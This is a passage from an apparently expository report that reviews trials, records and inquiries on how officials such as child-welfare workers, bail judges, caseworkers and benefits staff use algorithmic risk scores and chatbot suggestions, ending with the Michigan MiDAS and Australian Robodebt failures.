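The law did not allow the agency to let software decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened under a rule that investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. When the workers and the rule agreed about a child, they could use the actual outcome. When only the workers chose to investigate, Grimon and Mills assumed the child would have been just as well off without the visit, which favours the rule. When only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of assumptions about how much a visit would have helped.

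The teams with the score did slightly better than even this favourable version of the rule, unless visits help far more than seems realistic. But the difference could easily be due to chance, so the claim in the paper's abstract that the combination would outperform automation in efficiency is too strong. The evidence on equity is stronger. Compared with decisions by workers who had no score, the rule would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic children and children from low-income families, with no sign that this would have prevented more harm.

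The results support the broken-leg argument, since the workers had an important fact that the software lacked. They had this advantage because the developers built a tool that could not read the caller's report. A language model that read the report along with the family's history would be harder to outperform.

### Why workers set the scores aside

Douglas County, also in Colorado, had earlier introduced a similar tool from the same research centre through a year-long randomised trial that began in February 2019 (Centre for Social Data Analytics, *Douglas County Decision Aid*). According to the summary in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases but treated low-risk cases much as before. The trial was too small, and the pandemic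 disrupted it too much, to show whether children were better off.

Eiermann and colleagues also had transcripts of 41 team meetings, which showed how workers used the scores. The teams discussed 207 reports, spending an average of 12 minutes on each. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. Only some of the teams had access to the tool, however, so the other 205 reports were not all cases in which workers saw a score and kept to their decision.

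In one of the two cases, the team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse because important details were missing. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody had been able to rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other case, the team had decided against a new investigation into alleged sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A worker felt uncomfortable with that decision after seeing a score of 20, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case. In both cases, the score led workers to reconsider doubts that they could explain without referring to the score.

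Workers usually explained why the score was wrong. They often said it gave too much weight to the past. One team declined to investigate a child with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them. Workers also said the score left out recent events, such as a divorce that had led a parent to start drinking, and could not account for whether the person reporting was trustworthy or whether the family was already getting help.

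Many of these are good reasons to depart from a score, and a supervisor could check them against the file. Others were based on guesses about the software. Some workers expected high scores for families with criminal records, although the tool did not use the parents' criminal records. They had completed a three-hour training session, but some admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not understand what the scores meant. An official can explain clearly and sincerely why they rejected a score and still be wrong about what it measures.

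Workers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One called a score of 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the predicted chance of removal for each score, which could have helped them interpret a 12, but they discussed only the score. Even the highest score, 20, meant a 35 per cent chance of removal, so most children with that score would stay at home.

Nobody questioned a score that matched the team's decision. This resembles the selective adherence that researchers looked for among Dutch officials, except that these workers favoured their own first judgement of the case instead of a stereotype. A team that examines only the scores it disagrees with will rarely notice when it and the software have made the same mistake.

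The score may have had so little influence partly because Douglas County told teams to reach an initial decision before looking at it. In Grimon and Mills' trial, teams saw the score after hearing the allegation but before they finished deliberating. Deciding first protects people from copying a wrong score, but it may also make them reluctant to change their minds. The two trials differed in many other ways, so only a trial that varied the order could show whether it mattered.

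Eiermann and colleagues also found no association between scores and decisions, and take this as further evidence that the scores did not lead workers to reconsider. The lack of association alone is weak evidence, because Grimon and Mills found a nearly flat relationship too, in a trial where the score seems to have changed which children got a visit. The conversations are more convincing. In one, workers worried that a supervisor might reverse their decision because of the score. Arni and Körtner assume this kind of pressure, although here it came from a prediction of high risk.

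### A bail score before one judge

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or to require money. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, tested whether the Public Safety Assessment changed these decisions. The assessment uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to produce separate scores for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, plus a warning flag for violent crime. It combines the scores and the flag into a recommendation about bail. Court staff gave the assessment to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit.

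The table gives percentages calculated from the counts that Imai and colleagues report for 1,891 first arrests, whose outcomes they followed for two years.

| Decision or outcome | Without the assessment | With the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail below $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Cash bail of $1,000 or more | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
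| Arrestee committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Arrestee committed a new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The assessment made almost no difference overall. It could have raised or lowered the use of signature bonds by about four percentage points without the trial detecting it, which would matter in a busy court, but a large effect is unlikely. The trial also involved only one judge, so it is weak evidence of how others would respond.

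The judge may have learned little from the assessment. Even without seeing it, the judge set harsher bail for people with higher scores. The file included a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes a lawyer added details about the person's job, family or criminal history. Even an accurate score may not change the judge's decisions if it summarises facts the judge already knows.

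An average close to zero can also hide changes that cancel out. Imai and colleagues found evidence, which they call only suggestive, that the assessment made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high scores. They looked at several groups and outcomes, so some apparent differences would arise by chance.

To find out whether such changes were improvements, they needed to know who would have committed a crime if released. Nobody can observe this for every arrestee, because the judge's decision affects what the person can do. They used a statistical model to group people by how they would have behaved under different decisions, and tested how far the results depended on the model's assumptions. They concluded that the recommendations may be too severe unless preventing a crime matters much more than avoiding an unnecessary detention. If so, the judge was right not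 to follow them more closely. The conclusion depends on how we weigh the two mistakes, as it did for the threshold in Pickard's case.

### Letting software assign the cases

Peru's environmental enforcement agency went further and let an algorithm assign cases to its legal analysts, a decision that managers normally make. The analysts prepare cases against companies accused of breaking environmental rules. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, report a trial from the second half of 2023 that randomised whether a manager or the algorithm assigned an analyst's cases. The data cover 1,405 cases and 95 analysts.

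The algorithm estimated how long each case would take and filled each analyst's available time to complete as many cases as possible. It also spread the work more evenly than managers did. But analysts finished about 40 per cent of cases on time when managers assigned them, and about 5 percentage points fewer when the algorithm did, a loss of roughly one timely completion in eight. Delay matters because the agency must drop a case that runs past its legal deadline.

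Managers seem to have done better because they gave complicated cases to experienced analysts. They knew who wrote well and who understood the mining industry, which the agency's data didn't show. Managers use this knowledge every week, so it is a more ordinary advantage than noticing a broken leg. An agency could record some of this knowledge and give it to the software.

The algorithm also had an unusual handicap. The agency had not yet hired 34 of the analysts when it drew up their lists, so neither the software nor anyone else could match those cases to particular people. The trial therefore compared managers with one rather basic system. It did not test whether managers who could change the algorithm's list would have done better than managers or the algorithm alone.

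The agency also showed suggested completion dates for a random selection of cases. The dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, mostly in the cases that managers had assigned. Neither change affected fines or the number or outcome of appeals, so the work does not seem to have become more careless.

The algorithm's decisions were easier to account for, but the managers' decisions worked better in this trial. The agency could state exactly how the algorithm had assigned each case, and it could show an analyst that colleagues had similar workloads. A manager who relies on an impression of who writes well has a harder decision to defend. An agency that prefers whatever is easiest to explain may therefore get less done.

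### When a benefits assistant is wrong

Officials now also use chatbots, which are newer than scores and answer questions in ordinary sentences. In the Los Angeles experiment, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (*LLMs in social services*, 2026) asked 125 caseworkers 45 questions each about food-benefit rules. For 94 of them, a suggested answer appeared beside every question. Good chatbots made caseworkers much more accurate, but the researchers also deliberately gave some caseworkers wrong answers.

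The caseworkers were trained and had about four years' experience on average, but wrong suggestions did the most damage on questions they could have answered themselves. On roughly the easiest third of questions, a wrong suggestion reduced the share of correct answers by two-thirds.

The true effect may be somewhat smaller. Gosciak and colleagues classed many questions as easy because the caseworkers without suggestions had done well on them. Some of that success was luck, so the comparison probably overstates how well caseworkers would do on those questions without help. This bias is unlikely to account for the whole fall of two-thirds.

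Even the worst chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, raised caseworkers' overall accuracy by 8 points. That average can hide differences between questions. A poor assistant may be better than none for hard questions, but on a simple one it could lead a caseworker to give a client wrong advice when they would otherwise have known the answer. An agency could limit this by having the assistant answer only when it is very likely to be right, or only when the caseworker asks for help.

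In Chen, Esposito and colleagues' *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, the developer, Nava, describes the same experiment as showing an average improvement of 40 per cent. This is a relative increase, as average accuracy rose 21 percentage points, from 49 to about 70 per cent.

This experiment randomised who saw the suggestions but used invented questions, so it belongs more with the experiments on invented files than with the trials on real cases. Nava also tried its assistant in practice with 61 caseworkers for 14 weeks, without random assignment. About 65 per cent of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 questions each, or about one a week. Use declined over time. Caseworkers who rarely use the assistant are rarely exposed to its mistakes, but they also get little of the benefit found in the experiment.

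### What the trials measured

In the trials on real cases, officials who saw a score did not simply follow it. The Dane County judge decided much as before, the Colorado teams did not investigate high-scoring children much more often, and the Fribourg caseworkers gave more help to the people forecast to need it least. This looks very different from the behaviour of the students in the flight task, who followed 65 per cent of the aid's wrong instructions.

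Working conditions may explain much of the difference. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a report and discussed it before they saw a score, whereas Weller decided alone in less than a minute, with a recommendation already on his screen. None of the trials studied conditions like Weller's. Agencies that agree to a trial may also be better run than those that do not, and officials who know that researchers are watching may take more care. The Los Angeles caseworkers, who saw a direct answer beside each question, did follow many wrong answers.

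In these trials, the accuracy of a score also did not determine how much good it did. In Fribourg, a nearly worthless forecast changed whom caseworkers met, while the bail assessment barely affected a judge who already had similar information. Child-protection workers benefited from a score that gave them only part of the information they needed. An agency therefore cannot infer from a tool's accuracy whether its staff will make better decisions with it.

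Most of these trials measured outcomes, such as injuries, jobs, new crimes and completed cases, but did not test whether anyone could explain a decision to the person it affected. A child-protection team might prevent more injuries by using a score and still be unable to tell a mother why it had investigated her family. Because five people had to agree, it might also be unclear who should answer her. Arni and Körtner's model concerns accountability to a supervisor, but they did not observe supervisors questioning caseworkers. The Douglas County transcripts contain many of the reasons workers gave one another, but no outside official tested those reasons and the families did not hear them.

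Pickard's agency could measure this too. After tossing the coin for each claim, it could choose a few hundred decisions at random and, within a day or two, ask the caseworker to explain each one to an appeal official who did not know whether the caseworker had seen the score. The official would check the caseworker's reasons against the file and a record of which documents he had opened, since people sometimes remember evidence they never saw. The agency could then count how many decisions were right and how many had a reason that passed these checks. It might find that the score prevented wrongful suspensions but left caseworkers less able to justify the suspensions they made. It would then have to decide how many correct decisions to give up in exchange for decisions that somebody could explain to Pickard.

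## Records and interviews showing how officials use recommendations

Most agencies never run a trial, but a change in the law can produce a comparison almost as good. In Kentucky, a court officer telephones a judge after an arrest, and the judge decides within a few minutes whether the person must put up money to leave jail. Before the law changed, the officer could already tell the judge whether a checklist rated the person as a low, moderate or high risk for missing court or being arrested again. From 8 June 2011, a new law recommended bail without money for everyone rated low or moderate. It made no recommendation for people rated high, and the checklist stayed the same. Albright used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it.

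### The same prediction with a recommendation added

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reprints the checklist's twelve questions. Someone charged with a new offence while an earlier case is pending gets 7 points. A past misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug or alcohol abuse and the lack of a verified local address add 2 points each. A person with all four has 13 points, the highest moderate-risk score. Having no verified means of support adds 1 more point and makes the person high risk. After June 2011, the law recommended lenient bail for a person with 13 points but not for one with 14.

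After the change, judges set lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often just below this line than just above it. Part of the gap had other causes. Judges heard the word "moderate" for people just below the line and "high" for people just above it, and those above were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before June, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting this leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40 per cent over the 16 per cent rate of lenient bail among people who scored 14.

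The law also made discussing the risk level compulsory rather than optional, so some judges may have been reacting to a prediction they had not heard before. Albright estimates that judges had already considered the level in about 80 per cent of cases. In the April 2025 version of the paper, the estimated effect after adjusting for the remaining cases is 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, a rise of 30 to 40 per cent. The data cover less than three months before the law, so the estimate of the earlier gap is imprecise.

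Another comparison covers people charged only with a misdemeanour whose risk score was zero. A judge learns almost nothing from being told that such a person is low risk, yet the share of this group given lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

### Sharing the blame for a mistake

Most judges already knew the risk level, so the information in the recommendation should have changed very little. Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judge. Everybody can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but when a judge sets bail that someone cannot pay, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. McKay gives the example of Keith White, who spent 83 days in a Kentucky jail in 2018 because he could not pay $7,500. Judges who worry about blame therefore have a reason to be too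 harsh. After the law passed, a judge who set lenient bail could say that the legislature had recommended it.

Albright infers judges' fear of blame from the change in their decisions and did not measure it. Judges may instead have respected the legislature's wishes. They also had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, although a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough. If fear of blame explains the change, the recommendation should have had more effect on judges about to face an election, and researchers could test this with court records.

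An older study of sentencing in Maryland fits the same explanation. Officials there sometimes made arithmetic mistakes when calculating the sentence recommended by the state's guidelines. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offenders, but to discount those that were mistakenly high. A judge who gives a violent offender a short sentence risks public criticism, and a recommendation offers some protection.

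These findings weaken the argument that people who must answer for a decision will make it themselves. A judge's signature does not show how much of the decision was the judge's own. Kentucky's judges had the same powers and mostly the same information before and after June 2011, but they decided many cases differently once they could share the blame.

But sharing the blame may have improved the decisions. If judges had been setting unaffordable bail to protect themselves, the recommendation corrected this, and the legislature had to publicly defend its choice of 14 points. At Joan Pickard's agency, the recommendation to "suspend payment and refer for investigation" has the opposite effect, because it protects Tom Weller from blame for the choice that was already safer for him. An explicit recommendation to keep paying everyone below the threshold might help claimants more, because it would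 protect a caseworker who paid someone later found to have committed fraud.

### Judging overrides when outcomes are missing

The Kentucky study shows that recommendations change decisions, but it does not show whether judges are right when they reject one. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines that question using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

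As in the Dane County trial, nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues estimate this using the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so that all the judges see similar defendants. They take everyone with a risk score below some cut-off. One judge might release 80 per cent of this group, another 90 per cent, and a third nearly everyone. For each judge, they calculate the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. They plot this share against the judge's release rate and extend the line through the points to a release rate of 100 per cent. The value at that point estimates the share who would miss court or be arrested again if the algorithm released everyone below the cut-off.

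They repeat this for a range of cut-offs, then compare each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants. A judge does worse in this comparison only by choosing the wrong people to release, so being more lenient than the algorithm's designers does not count against a judge.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69 per cent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. The 69 per cent estimate is imprecise, and the true share could be anywhere from about 40 to 97 per cent. The 90 per cent estimate is more robust, since a method that makes weaker assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judge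 detained still puts the share at 87 per cent or more.

The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of these missed court or were arrested again. If the judges had released everybody, the estimated figure would have been 14.7 per cent. So the people they kept in jail were probably at lower risk of missing court or being arrested again, on average, than the people they released.

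These judges had little chance to discover unusual facts that the algorithm had missed. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and they typically asked the defendant nothing during the hearing itself, which lasted less than five minutes. The results are strong evidence against overrides like these, but weaker evidence against overrides by officials who make inquiries, such as a caseworker who phones the hospital to ask about a payment.

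### What the better judges did differently

About 10 per cent of the judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and they gave similar weight to the facts it used. Their better results seem to come from how they treated facts it ignored.

The weaker judges were less willing than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact helps much to predict whether someone will miss court or be arrested again. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult and people about whom a court officer had recorded a specific warning, both of which do predict these outcomes. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic facts such as race when setting money bail, while the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and what the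 person could afford to pay.

The better judges also ordered supervision about 13 percentage points more often and drug or alcohol conditions about 9 points more often. If supervision itself gets people to court, some of these judges' apparent skill at choosing whom to release is due to the supervision they ordered.

The judges also differed in how they reacted after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide or rape, while already on release. Over their next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Angelova and colleagues treat this as an overreaction to a vivid event that gives no information about the next defendant, since the judge who heard the case had usually not been the one who released the person arrested. Albright points out that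 such a crime may also make leniency more damaging to a judge's reputation. On that reading, the prospect of having to answer for a release made the weaker judges' decisions worse.

Of eight characteristics tested as predictors of which judges can be trusted with overrides, only police experience gave a significant result. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. If none of the eight mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would still be about one in three. Past performance is a better guide. When a judge's misconduct rate in early cases was estimated to be one percentage point higher than the algorithm's, the rate in later cases was on average 0.69 points higher. Even so, with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could not reliably rate individuals.

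### Overrides that serve another aim

Bail judges in that city may consider only the risk that someone will miss court or be arrested again, so it is fair to evaluate them by how well they predict that risk. Sentencing judges have other aims. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia after the state began giving judges risk scores. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges continued to treat young people leniently, seeing them as less blameworthy, even though young people reoffend more and so get high scores. A researcher who counts only reoffending would class these overrides as mistakes, even if the judges knew the risk.

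Sweden's public employment service also has more than one aim. It tries to help the people most likely to stay unemployed and to raise employment overall, but the people at greatest risk do not always gain most from a programme. Its software predicts each person's chance of finding work and recommends either a support programme or an independent job search. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) compares caseworkers' choices in 2022 with those recommendations. The booking system assigned job seekers to caseworkers more or less at random, so she could use the method that Angelova and colleagues had developed for studying judges.

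If programmes go to the people who most need them, the people left to search alone should be those who find work most easily. The share of people left to search alone who found work was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers' choices than it would have been if the caseworkers had always followed the software. Only 20 per cent of caseworkers did better than the software by this measure. Overall employment, the service's second aim, was also lower when caseworkers departed from the recommendations more often.

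Bad predictions may be only part of the explanation. Swedish caseworkers must record a reason when they depart from a recommended programme, and sometimes the reason was that the person had a good chance of finding work on their own. These people did find work more often than a random selection would have. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers were partly pursuing other aims. But doing better than chance is a low standard, and caseworkers may have given this reason only in the clearest cases.

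One of these aims may have been fairness between groups. The software recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers reduced the imbalance in who got help by giving more of the places to people born in Sweden. Employment then fell among the Swedish-born and did not change among immigrants.

The recorded reasons also help with accountability. A manager can check a reason like "good chance of finding work" six months later. If Weller had been required to write "the extra pay looks like undeclared wages", his agency could have counted how often that reason was wrong, and it might have discovered the problem with course fees before Pickard's renewal.

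Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied child-protection screening in a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see a family's risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. According to the draft, access to the score led teams to take up fewer low-risk reports and to send more of the rest to a less intrusive kind of assessment. The effects were small and faded over time, even as teams consulted the score more often.

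These results are tentative. After the county introduced the score, morning teams took up 48 per cent of reports and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average risk was about the same. Haim and Vaithianathan cannot tell how much of this difference came from the score, because the county's older records do not reliably show the time of day and so cannot establish how morning and afternoon meetings differed before. The draft also contradicts itself about whether the score raised or lowered the rate for the lowest-risk families.

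One of its findings resembles what happened in Kentucky. The screen showed each score in a colour, and teams took up more cases and opened more formal investigations when a score was just on the red side of the line between orange and red than when it was just on the orange side, although the predicted risk was almost the same. Nobody had told the teams what to do about a red score. However, of the other three colour changes, two had no effect and one had an effect in the unexpected direction, so this finding could be chance.

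### A software fault in Allegheny County

The best evidence for human review in an agency's own records comes from a software fault at Allegheny County's child-protection hotline. The hotline began using a risk score from 1 to 20 in August 2016. A worker who has taken a call sees the score before deciding whether to send an investigator. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the software marks the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

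For a time, the software's database queries wrongly returned zeros for some facts, so it calculated scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what each score should have been and found that workers were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Workers' decisions had changed noticeably after the county introduced the tool, so they had not simply been ignoring it.

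They could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. A worker who could see several earlier reports on her screen would have had good reason to doubt a low score. The hospital's letter gave Weller the same kind of opportunity.

The workers may not have realised the software was faulty. Anyone who weighs a score against her own impression of a case will reject wrong scores more often than right ones if her impression is reasonably good. This is useful even if she cannot recognise a fault. But most of the errors were small, so the episode is weaker evidence of how workers would respond to a score that was badly wrong.

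The corrected scores may also be slightly misleading. Some differ from the originals because the records changed as a case developed, for example when the county identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. An investigation could cause such a change, so the corrected score might partly reflect the decision it is supposed to test. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered much less than the false zeros.

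*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* draws a stronger conclusion from the study, that people and software together did better than either people alone or full automation. Its evidence is that a larger share of the investigated families received services after the county introduced the tool. This can support the claim that the combination did better than people alone, though other things may have changed too. But the county never let the software decide by itself, so the study cannot show that the combination did better than full automation.

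The Allegheny workers look much better than the bail judges, but the two studies used different tests. The Allegheny study tested whether workers rejected a larger share of wrong scores than of right ones, which they did. Angelova and colleagues tested whether a judge's changes improved the decisions overall. The reviewer in the earlier example of 1,000 claims passed the first test but failed the second.

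### Reading an override rate

Critics of human review often cite the share of recommendations that officials reject. From 2014, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change a profile but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to official data in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015). In Spain, a system called VioGén rates the risk that a victim of partner violence will be attacked again. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that police officers kept the automatic rating about 95 per cent of the time.

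A high rate of agreement between officials and a program does not by itself prove that the officials defer to it. Suppose that an official and a program each get 97 per cent of yes-or-no cases right, and that their mistakes are independent. They will agree about 94 per cent of the time even if the official never looks at the program's answer. They will agree more often if they rely on the same facts and so make some of the same mistakes.

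The Polish clerks and their software agreed in 99.4 per cent of cases. Two independent judges of yes-or-no cases would each have to be right about 99.7 per cent of the time to agree that often. Nobody can predict a person's job prospects that well, so most clerks probably did not reach the same view separately. But they may have accepted the software's profiles for reasons other than trust. A clerk might have disagreed with a profile but lacked the time to change it, or expected trouble from a supervisor. A clerk could also have avoided an unwanted profile by recording an answer differently before the software calculated it, which would not count as an override.

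A high override rate can be just as misleading, because it can look like careful review. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the London police testing live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. Officers were right to reject many matches, but they still trusted the system far too much. They rejected 16 of the 42 matches they considered, or 38 per cent, and judged the other 26 credible. They managed to stop 22 of those 26 people, and 14 of the 22 turned out to be the wrong person.

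In Kentucky, too, judges rejected roughly half of the recommendations for lenient bail after the law took effect. A regulator who looked only at this rate would have seen no sign of deference, although the recommendations had changed many decisions. Researchers could detect this influence only because they knew how the same judges had decided without the recommendations. The rate is also a poor guide to the quality of the overrides, since the better and worse bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the algorithm equally often.

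### What officials say about their own practice

Officials describe themselves as fairly independent of the software. In *From Satisficing to Artificing* (2021), Snow interviewed street-level bureaucrats who used algorithmic tools and asked whether they ignored the tool, deferred to it or combined it with their own judgement. Most combined the two, which Snow calls "artificing". Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. How officials used a tool seemed to depend partly on whether they understood it, saw some value in it and had a chance to change it.

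The Douglas County transcripts also showed workers disputing scores, so these accounts may well be accurate. But interviews are a poor way to detect the kind of influence Albright found. A Kentucky judge who set lenient bail for someone with 13 points could sincerely say he had considered everything and reached his own conclusion, but he could not know that he would have required money bail from the same person a year earlier.

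For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from outside organisations between June and August 2025 about AI in British local government, particularly in services for children with special educational needs. Several described council staff secretly using ChatGPT and similar tools, sometimes pasting in confidential case notes. One said that more than a thousand users a month were reaching ChatGPT through a council's network.

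Participants also worried that staff trusted the results too readily, and some wanted people to keep making the important decisions. One said that AI should not yet be used for decisions that affect benefit payments or claims. Most of the remedies they proposed were different, such as data-protection assessments, training shared between councils and AI tools built by the public sector. They also described what Lyu and colleagues call a "liability mismatch", in which the person formally responsible for overseeing an AI system lacks the authority or ability to intervene. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but here people inside the organisations noticed the problem before a scandal. Lyu and colleagues recruited a small sample through professional networks, so they can show that these problems exist but not how common they are. Some participants set policy or advised councils rather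 than handling cases, so some of their accounts were second-hand.

One participant described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different", and she noticed only because she read it. The participant said that otherwise the person she was helping might not have received the right care plan. Human review worked in this case, but the social worker could compare the summary with the original assessment, which many reviewers cannot do. A manager who saw only the summary could have missed the error even after reading it carefully.

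The incident would also be hard to find in a council's records. Kentucky's courts kept the facts behind each risk score and the judge's decision, and Sweden's employment service kept the recommendation and the caseworker's reason for rejecting it. But when a social worker files a summary, the file contains only the version she submitted, whether she corrected the mistake or missed it, and it may not show that software wrote the summary.

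## Official inquiries into decisions that went wrong

When software harms enough people, an auditor, a court or a commission may obtain the emails and testimony that ordinary case files lack. Four such cases come from Michigan, Australia, the Netherlands and American health insurance. Some of the decisions involved no official, while in the insurance case a doctor made the final decision.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

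In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. It compared what benefit claimants had told the agency with what their employers had reported. If the two did not match, MiDAS issued a finding of fraud "very quickly and without any human intervention", the law professor Steve Gray told Michigan Public (2015). The state could demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

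A mismatch between the income reported by a claimant and by her employer could be innocent. Northern Express describes a claimant called Martin, whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. If she had earned 100 dollars one week and 300 the next, she would have reported 200 twice. A clerk who added the two weeks together would have seen that the totals matched, but MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. Martin needed a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

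The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting its computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015. When it reviewed its old findings, it separated those the computer had made alone from those with "some level of staff involvement", according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It reviewed more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000 of them, WKAR (2017) reported. The computer alone had made 40,195 of the findings, and 85 per cent of those were wrong. These figures imply that roughly 45 per cent of the findings with staff involvement were also wrong.

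| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Computer with some staff involvement | about 22,000 | about 9,800 | about 45% |

The often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases (Michigan Public's *State review*, 2016).

The error rate in the table is about half as high when staff were involved, but this is weak evidence of how carefully they worked, because the table covers only cases that ended in a finding of fraud and leaves out any accusations that staff rejected. Suppose staff received the same mixture of cases as the computer, with 85 false accusations in every 100, and approved all 15 true ones. For 45 per cent of their findings to be wrong, they must have approved about 12 false accusations and stopped the other 73, which would be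 an excellent record. But if only 45 per cent of the accusations they received were false, they could have approved every one without reading it and produced the same figure. "Some level of staff involvement" could also mean anything from telephoning the employer to clicking a button.

On either reading, the agency later reversed nearly half of the fraud findings that a person had helped make. Some of the claimants in these cases may have been overpaid through an honest mistake, but the agency had accused them of fraud.

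Gray noticed the problem when he saw a sudden increase in fraud cases. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had failed to notify people properly in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. Of the people who did appeal, only 8 per cent lost on the question of fraud. Failure to appeal was very weak evidence of guilt in Michigan, because the later review covered people who had not appealed and the agency reversed 70 per cent of their cases too.

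Michigan now requires staff to review every accusation of fraud. Tony Paris, a lawyer for claimants, told Bridge Michigan that he still heard every day from people with problems like the earlier ones. His calls are not a measure of how common the problems were. A claimant who made a mistake on a form could choose "I needed the money" from a menu of explanations for seeking benefits, and the system could treat that answer as a sign of fraud (Sugar Law Center's *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well*). Adding a reviewer may not be enough, because a reviewer who sees only that answer in the file may make the same mistake as the software.

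### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme also compared two sets of income figures. People on benefits had told the Department of Human Services what they earned each fortnight. The department took each person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight. Suppose a student earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits, but the department calculated that she had earned 1,000 dollars in each of those fortnights. It would then demand repayment unless she could prove otherwise.

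The scheme looked for overpayments going back to 2010–11, so some people needed payslips that were several years old. By late 2016, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal.

A royal commission, an official inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It concluded that the scheme's automation had removed the human element and was "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The conclusion is convincing in the student's case, because an official who asked her employer for dates would have found the mistake. But the scheme began in July 2015 with a manual programme, which the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* counts as part of Robodebt. An official who followed the averaging method would have demanded the same money from her.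 The method was unlawful, so officials could have protected her only if they were free to reject it.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that some officials saw the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, received legal advice that averaging might not comply with the law. In March 2015, a committee of ministers approved a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

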